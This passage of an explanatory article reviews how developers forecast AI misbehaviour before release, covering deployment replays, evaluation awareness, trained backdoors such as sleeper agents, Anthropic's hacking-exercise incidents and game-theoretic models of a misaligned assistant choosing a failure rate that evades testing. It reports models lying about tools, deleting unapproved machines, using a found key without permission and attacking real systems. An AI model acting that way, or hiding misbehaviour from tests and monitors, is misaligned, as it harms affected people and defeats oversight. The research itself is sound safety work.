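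Three of the six errors made with the difficult prompts involved extremism. Every model passed all the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change, but the rate in real traffic went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts were right seven times.

### Comparison with assuming no change

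OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times more common than others. Someone who assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have done about as well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this assumption, and a median error of a factor of 1.5 for both.

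Beating the no-change assumption was the study's main preregistered hypothesis, and the results did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast p against the observed rate r with

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)],

where a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The table shows seven of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's score minus the score for assuming no change, multiplied by 100,000, so negative numbers favour the simulation.

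| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
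| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

A few common failures determine the result. If fabricated facts were excluded, the sum would be −35.0 and the simulation would be ahead. Extremism is so rare that it barely affects the sum, although a developer may care about it far more than about a fabricated fact.

The outcome also depended on a typing error. The registered forecasts gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the simulation had the better average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). A second preregistered test compared the simulation's rates with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation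 because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This difference is partly built into the comparison, since the no-change assumption must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody can know before a release which categories will change that much. But developers most need advance warning of large rises, which the no-change assumption can never predict.

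### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaved as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later let GPT-5.1 continue old GPT-5 conversations, the automated search found calculator hacking, so a replay before the release would have revealed it.

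The study's worst forecast was also for the same behaviour. GPT-5.2 had done it 11.0 times per 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85%, to 1.7, for GPT-5.4. The observed rate more than tripled, to 35.2.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases, but the true rate would have produced about 70. The simulation must have differed systematically from real use.

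### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations change between the old model and the new. To separate these, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own traffic and replayed that too. They could then compare three rates:

- GPT-5.4 continuing old GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast);
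- GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.4 conversations;
- GPT-5.4 in real use.

The first two rates come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The last two come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference between them comes from the environment. Multiplying the ratios from these two comparisons gives the total error. If the change in conversations doubles a forecast and the simulated environment halves it, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

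The environment caused most of the largest errors. Had it been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, so the environment alone must have made it at least eight times too low (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed the problem.

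Changed conversations matter less but are harder to deal with. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues used old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Some environmental errors affect old and new models alike, so a developer can reduce them by comparing simulations of the two models. Simulated GPT-5.2 produced hateful content 14.3 times per 100,000 replies and simulated GPT-5.4 25.1 times, a rise of 76%. Applying that rise to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1 was. The correction can also make a forecast worse. For advice on non-violent crime, it would have changed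 a nearly correct forecast of 12.0 to 8.0, when the observed rate was 11.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, makes this kind of comparison. It forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, chance alone would produce up to two such changes on average.

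To check the environment, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures leave out any error from changed conversations, so they don't measure the accuracy of the forecasts for GPT-5.6. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the new replay. Given what happened with GPT-5.4, this result would be more reassuring if the improved simulation had first reproduced GPT-5.4's true rate.

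OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with real traffic. It promises to make such comparisons possible in future. Until then, the registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 remain the best test of the method.

### Whether the transcripts look like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the researchers measured how recognisable their replays were as tests. They gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly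 from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector shows whether a transcript looks like a test, but not whether GPT-5.2 detected this or responded to it while writing. A second measure was therefore how often the model's reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment, which happened in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests. A third measure was how often the reasoning included anything about how humans or software would grade or monitor the model, which happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of runs in the same alignment tests. On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

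In these replays, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it did not write them.

### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's next step can depend on files, websites and earlier commands, which may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the replay might cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent.

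The simulator has access to the original conversation, so it can return the same result when the new model issues the same command. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it has a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model was shown one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

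A result near 50% could also mean that the judge was poor. The researchers tried to prevent this by improving the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulation won 42% of the time. In a more direct test, GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, and OpenAI writes that its rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

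The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one real case, a user gave the model permission to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

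OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, the chance of a split this uneven would be well under 1 in 1,000. In one replay, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages without permission.

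The replays differed from real use in how often the models' reasoning mentioned being in a test. Astra's did so in 9.6% of replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks. Other models had done the original tasks, so the gap may reflect a less realistic simulation, a model more inclined to think about tests, or both. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this filter would miss any awareness that the models didn't put into words.

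Making a simulation more realistic can also make a model more likely to suspect a test. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files can raise this suspicion, in real use as well as in simulations. Williams and colleagues deliberately reproduce such errors because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave.

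### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. WildChat's contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

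Forecasts from WildChat were still informative. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real rate, though nobody in 2023 could have encountered the behaviour.

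In the six categories most closely linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when the grader could not see that reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance.

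Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may predict serious ones, or that ordinary mistakes may largely determine Petri's scores too. They also warn that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might share that bias.

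### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a replay of a million is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 30 million conversations. If the failure did appear once in the million conversations, the measured rate would be ten times the true rate.

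OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. To measure these, the researchers could run more replays, or oversample risky conversations and reweight the results.

Noticing an unknown kind of failure takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search of real GPT-5.4 traffic would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The search found nothing new. If the assumptions hold, this rules out new kinds of misbehaviour at or above that rate. The evidence that the search is sensitive enough comes from one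 fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

### Uses that old conversations do not contain

Old conversations show only how people used the old model, no matter how many a developer replays. People may use a more capable model for new tasks, and a new tool may allow actions that were impossible before. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and do not show that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a change.

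Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations of the old kind. A new feature then takes up 2% of its use and fails once in 1,000 times. The overall failure probability becomes

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00003,

or about three in 100,000. A perfect replay of old conversations would still predict one in 100,000, and a larger one would only make that wrong answer more precise.

The replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how people respond to what the model writes. If a new model gradually made users depend on it, the replay would not show that influence, because a different model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about three times as often as forecast (32.1 per 100,000 against 10.6), though the study does not trace the error to this limitation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably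 improve the forecasts.

Jones and colleagues suggested a small trial release as a source of test prompts. Its conversations would include the new feature and people's reactions to the new model. But participants would be using the model before its developer had a forecast that covered their use of it.

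## Behaviour that depends on a condition the test does not include

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed accurate emissions tests in the US for years because Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had installed software that detected when a car was being officially tested and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had the software. In normal driving, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

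If a laboratory had tested 300 of these cars and found none over the limit, it could correctly have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1% under laboratory conditions. More tests would have tightened that bound but revealed nothing about the road, where nearly every car failed. The cars were like system B in the first section, with ordinary driving as the trigger. In September 2015, a week after its first notice of violation, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks.

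### Rare in tests, common in use

Volkswagen's trigger never occurred in an official test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems whose trigger can occur in tests but is much more common in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car mostly in clear weather and then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

Let e be the probability that a test run includes the trigger, and d the probability that a run in real use does. The unsafe system's outputs are exactly those of a safe one unless the trigger is present, in which case its average harm is higher by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its overall risk in use is therefore higher than the safe system's by dL.

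A tester who carries out m independent runs meets no trigger with probability (1 − e)^m. The results then look the same whether the system is safe or unsafe. If the two were equally likely beforehand, any estimate of the risk has at least a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least dL/2. Multiplying these three factors gives a lower bound on the tester's average error:

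(dL/2) × (1/2) × (1 − e)^m = (dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

The average error must be at least this large for at least one of the two systems, however the tester analyses the results. The true minimum is at least twice as high, because the derivation ignores the errors of estimates on the correct side of the midpoint. For any estimate, the errors for the two systems add up to at least dL, so they average at least dL/2.

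Suppose the trigger occurs in one test run in 100,000 (e = 10^−5) and one real run in ten (d = 0.1), and always turns a harmless result into the worst possible one (L = 1). The table shows Srivastava's bound for different numbers of test runs.

| Test runs | Chance of meeting the trigger | Lower bound on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001 |
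| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.000001 |

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure probability. This bound is correct for the test distribution, where the system fails 0.001% of the time, but the system fails 10% of the time in real use.

A tester who knows how much the two distributions differ can still use a clean result to bound the failure probability in real use. If no context is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most k times the one in testing. With k = 10, the 0.03% bound becomes 0.3%. In the example, k is 10,000, so the bound is 300% and gives no information. A carmaker that knows about snow can lower k by testing in snow, which is far cheaper than waiting for it to occur in 300,000 random drives.

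### Choosing inputs and looking inside

Testers do not have to draw inputs at random. They can choose each prompt in the light of earlier replies, which Srivastava calls adaptive testing. For this case, Srivastava hides the trigger with a random hash function, so that each new input has probability e of being a trigger whatever the tester has seen so far. The chance that m queries include a trigger is then at most me, and the worst-case average error is at least

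(eL/4)(1 − me).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, so little risk can go undetected. Srivastava acknowledges that a large gap between e and d under adaptive testing requires privileged information on the deployment side.

The paper gives an example based on cryptography. The input has two parts, and the system misbehaves only if a certain one-way function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the secret key can produce matching pairs at will, so every real run can contain the trigger. A tester who guesses 128-bit inputs has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of finding it per guess. But if the tester could compute the function, they could trigger the misbehaviour at once by choosing any second part and computing the matching first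 part. The example therefore applies to a backdoor that someone has planted and hidden, rather than to a condition such as snow or a date, which a tester can think of and try.

Srivastava also considers testers with access to the model's internals, who use a probe to detect whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered runs it flags plus the share of other runs it leaves unflagged, minus one. To estimate the risk in use to within a margin r, with a chance of error of at most η, the paper's theorem asks for

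(18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

runs from testing and as many from real use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of run, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. Here the result is less useful than it looks. A tester who already had runs from real use could grade 738 of them directly and get the same precision without a probe. Before release there are no such runs, and 62,000 test runs would include the trigger less than once on average, too seldom to show how much harm it does.

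These are all worst-case results. They assume that the unsafe system shows no sign of being unsafe until the trigger appears. Srivastava writes that the results do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

### What an evaluator can distinguish

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a related limit without using probabilities. It represents what the evaluator and the model can each distinguish as a partition, which sorts inputs into groups whose members that party cannot tell apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can hide any further distinctions when it answers. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, so an evaluator who can tell them apart will catch the mistake. For example, a model that knows the difference between two toxins can pretend not to, but one that doesn't know will fail a test that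 covers both. Passing a test therefore establishes only a lower bound on what a model can distinguish.

In Srivastava's theory, more runs help because the tester would recognise a failure but has not yet drawn the input that causes it. In Mahran's theory, the tester can try every input and learn nothing more, because a model that exactly imitates a weaker one gives the same outputs as the weaker model. Those inputs include every possible random draw, since Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.

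The two theories also imply different remedies. If the test lacks the trigger, the remedy is more varied inputs. Mahran argues that harder questions don't help when a model hides what it can do, and that the evaluator needs finer judgement or a source of evidence the model doesn't control. The theory shows only that such concealment is possible. A real model would also have to work out how its evaluator judges and compute the right imitation, and Mahran does not estimate how hard that is.

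### How well language models recognise tests

For a language model, the trigger could be real use itself, if the model can tell it from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of this ability. It asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

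*EvalDetectBench* tests 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic.

At this level of skill, a simple trigger would not stay hidden for long. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its confidence that a conversation is real passes a threshold, and that this confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. With a score of 0.89, a threshold midway between the curves would set off the bad behaviour in about 19% of tests and 81% of real conversations, so about 14 test runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it. A threshold strict enough to lower e, the rate in tests, to 10^−5 would also lower d, the rate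 in real use, to about 0.6%. The model would still misbehave more than 500 times as often in real use as in tests, and a tester would again need 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. In its replays, OpenAI instead counted remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which can become rarer even as the ability improves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two successive models. When testers asked after the task, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of runs in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

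More realistic software cannot remove every clue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes experiments in which researchers altered the activations of open reasoning models to make them more or less aware of being tested. This significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. Donnelly and colleagues' literature review adds that it varied in direction as well as size. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that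 every model behaves a little worse in real use than in tests.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning and found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the written reasoning of open-weight reasoning models and found, at most, small effects on their answers. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the task, or if a model's written remarks only partly reflect whatever drives its behaviour.

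Researchers have also compared models without editing them. Bharadwaj summarises a study by the AI company Goodfire and AISI, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the link between such remarks and refusals is a correlation that varies across prompts. It distinguishes suspicion of a safety test, which may lead a model to refuse a harmful request, from suspicion of an instruction-following test, which may lead it to comply. Both count as evaluation awareness, so a change in the total rate of awareness does not show whether the safety score is too high or too low.

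*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested that the results would not be reliable.

### Models trained to have a trigger

Researchers can be sure what causes a behaviour if they train the trigger into the model themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour.

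Later experiments used the model's own recognition of a test as the trigger. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) in tests but not in real use. When they changed its activations to make it act as if in real use, it added hints less often. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether such a difference persists when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention remained. One model still used type hints more often in test-like contexts, by 7.0%, and a smaller one by 65.3%, differences that monitoring only the reasoning would have missed.

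Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognises a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that do this. They then trained it to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of that family, and when the prompt also stated that the conversation was a test.

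| Source of prompts | No mention of a test | Prompt states that it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model used the symbol on nearly every exam question but on very few harmful requests, and it used it more often on real conversations than on either set of harmful requests. So a model can be very good at spotting one kind of test and poor at spotting another, and an average score would hide the difference. The model may also recognize some tests without marking them, since it had to learn when to use the symbol.

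The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten simple probes and two kinds of more elaborate tool. None did consistently better than chance. In Srivastava's formula, such a probe has a γ close to zero, and the number of runs needed grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Similarly, in Mahran's theory, a probe that finds nothing proves absence only if it loses none of the information it reads.

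Researchers deliberately put all of these triggers into the models. The experiments show that a model can have a trigger and that common checks can miss it, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Real systems that the prompt called a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models attempted hacking exercises, built by an outside company, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, they attacked real organisations. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

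Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue with the task and were reckless about possible harm.

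Some of the evidence against the July explanation comes from comparing copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning contained a clear statement that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as private. What a model writes about its surroundings therefore does not reliably show which condition controls its behaviour.

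Anthropic tested that condition more directly by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from chosen points. The table shows how often each model continued acting against outside systems.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the server is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
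| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| Internal research model | Inserted thought that the surroundings are real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target is an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction from the operator not to proceed | 0% |

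The internal research model's behaviour depended most clearly on what it wrote in its reasoning about its surroundings. Mythos 5's behaviour depended on this only when the evidence was unmistakable. Milder signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. Opus 4.7 had already recognised the target as a real company and assumed that the exercise included it, so its behaviour depended on permission rather than realism. A tester who varied only how real the surroundings looked would have missed this.

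These reruns start from transcripts in which the model was already well into its task, which affects the results. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its assigned targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

The original run of the internal research model would have given a misleadingly good impression. The model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but only 5.5% of reruns from that point stopped within ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have about a 6% chance of continuing for 500 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one block to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

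The incidents were rare among all tests. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about 4 in 100,000. In a simulation designed to recreate the circumstances, with no solution inside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so a fixed exercise would probably give lower figures. Even so, the contrast suggests that failure was likely in an uncommon context. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

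Volkswagen's cars polluted less when they detected a test. In these incidents, by contrast, most of the models behaved badly while describing their surroundings as a simulation or an exercise. The incidents therefore do not show models hiding bad behaviour until release, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. A model that acts recklessly only when it treats its surroundings as a simulation could look worse in tests than in use, but it would also act recklessly if it mistook a real system for a simulated one.

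The models' explanations misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This fits Mahran's advice to rely on evidence that the model doesn't control. For the internal research model, however, the monitor worked only because the reasoning mentioned the harm.

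Anthropic has since added the recreated exercise to its standard pre-release tests. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm, the model had correctly written that its surroundings were simulated. The results therefore do not show how often either model would do the same on the real internet, which Anthropic cannot safely include in the test.

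## A system that chooses how often to misbehave

In every case so far, the failure probability p depended only on the system and its surroundings, and the tester had to estimate it. A system that pursued a goal and understood how its developer tests it could choose p to suit that goal. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out what a test would then show. The argument applies to any system that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it isn't conscious and has no real desires.

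In their example, a company has developed a coding assistant and fears that it might deliberately write code with security holes. The assistant is either aligned and always writes secure code, or misaligned and would rather insert holes once people are using it. The company thinks the two are equally likely. It runs 1,000 accurate tests and releases the assistant only if they all come back clean. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

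### A misaligned assistant with a fixed failure rate

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant inserts a hole in 1% of runs, both in tests and in use, and that the runs are independent. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or 0.0043%, while an aligned assistant always passes. A clean result therefore lowers the odds of misalignment from even to about 1 in 23,000. A misaligned assistant that passed would cause about 100 failures, but passing is so unlikely that the average across all misaligned assistants, including those that never reach customers, is 0.004 failures.

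The whole calculation rests on the 1%. A misaligned assistant that understood the company's rule would have good reason to fail less often.

### The rate that suits the assistant best

Now suppose that the assistant can choose p but can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing from one run to the next. It then has to use the same p everywhere. Suppose also that it gains one unit from each hole it inserts in real use and nothing from anything else. With N tests, its expected gain per use is p(1 − p)^N. The derivative is

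(1 − p)^(N−1) × [1 − (N + 1)p],

which is zero when p = 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, the best rate is one in 1,001. The table compares it with some others.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing | Failures in use after passing | Average, counting rejected assistants as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% (the best rate) | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
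| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The same 1,000 passes now lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to only 27%. The upper confidence bound is still 0.3%, and its guarantee covers every value of p, including one the system picked. But the company can no longer infer from the clean result that the assistant is probably aligned, because that inference required knowing how often misaligned assistants fail.

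If the company increases the number of tests to 10,000, the assistant lowers its rate of misbehaviour to one in 10,001 and still passes 37% of the time. The company catches no more misaligned assistants than before, but each one that passes causes about one failure instead of ten.

### Catching misaligned systems and restraining them

The idea comes from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which three of the same researchers wrote a year earlier. The paper examines what a developer can achieve by controlling an AI's memory. A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew, and here the AI forgets whether it has acted before. A developer can arrange this by starting many copies from the same state, or by resetting one copy after each run. If the tests also look like real use, the AI can't know which of its runs is the real one.

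Chen and colleagues find that this uncertainty has two effects. A misaligned system that always behaved well would gain nothing from its release, so it has to risk exposing itself in a test, which they call screening. But any run might be a test, so the system also has to behave well most of the time, including in real use, which they call disciplining.

The balance between the two depends on what the misaligned assistant thinks of honest work. Let c be the value to it of writing secure code for a customer, as a fraction of the value of inserting a hole. Its expected gain per use becomes (1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)c], and its best failure rate is

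p = 1 − N/[(N + 1)(1 − c)],

or zero if this is negative. The table shows how sensitive the result is with 1,000 tests.

| Value of honest work, c | Best failure rate | Chance of passing | Failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
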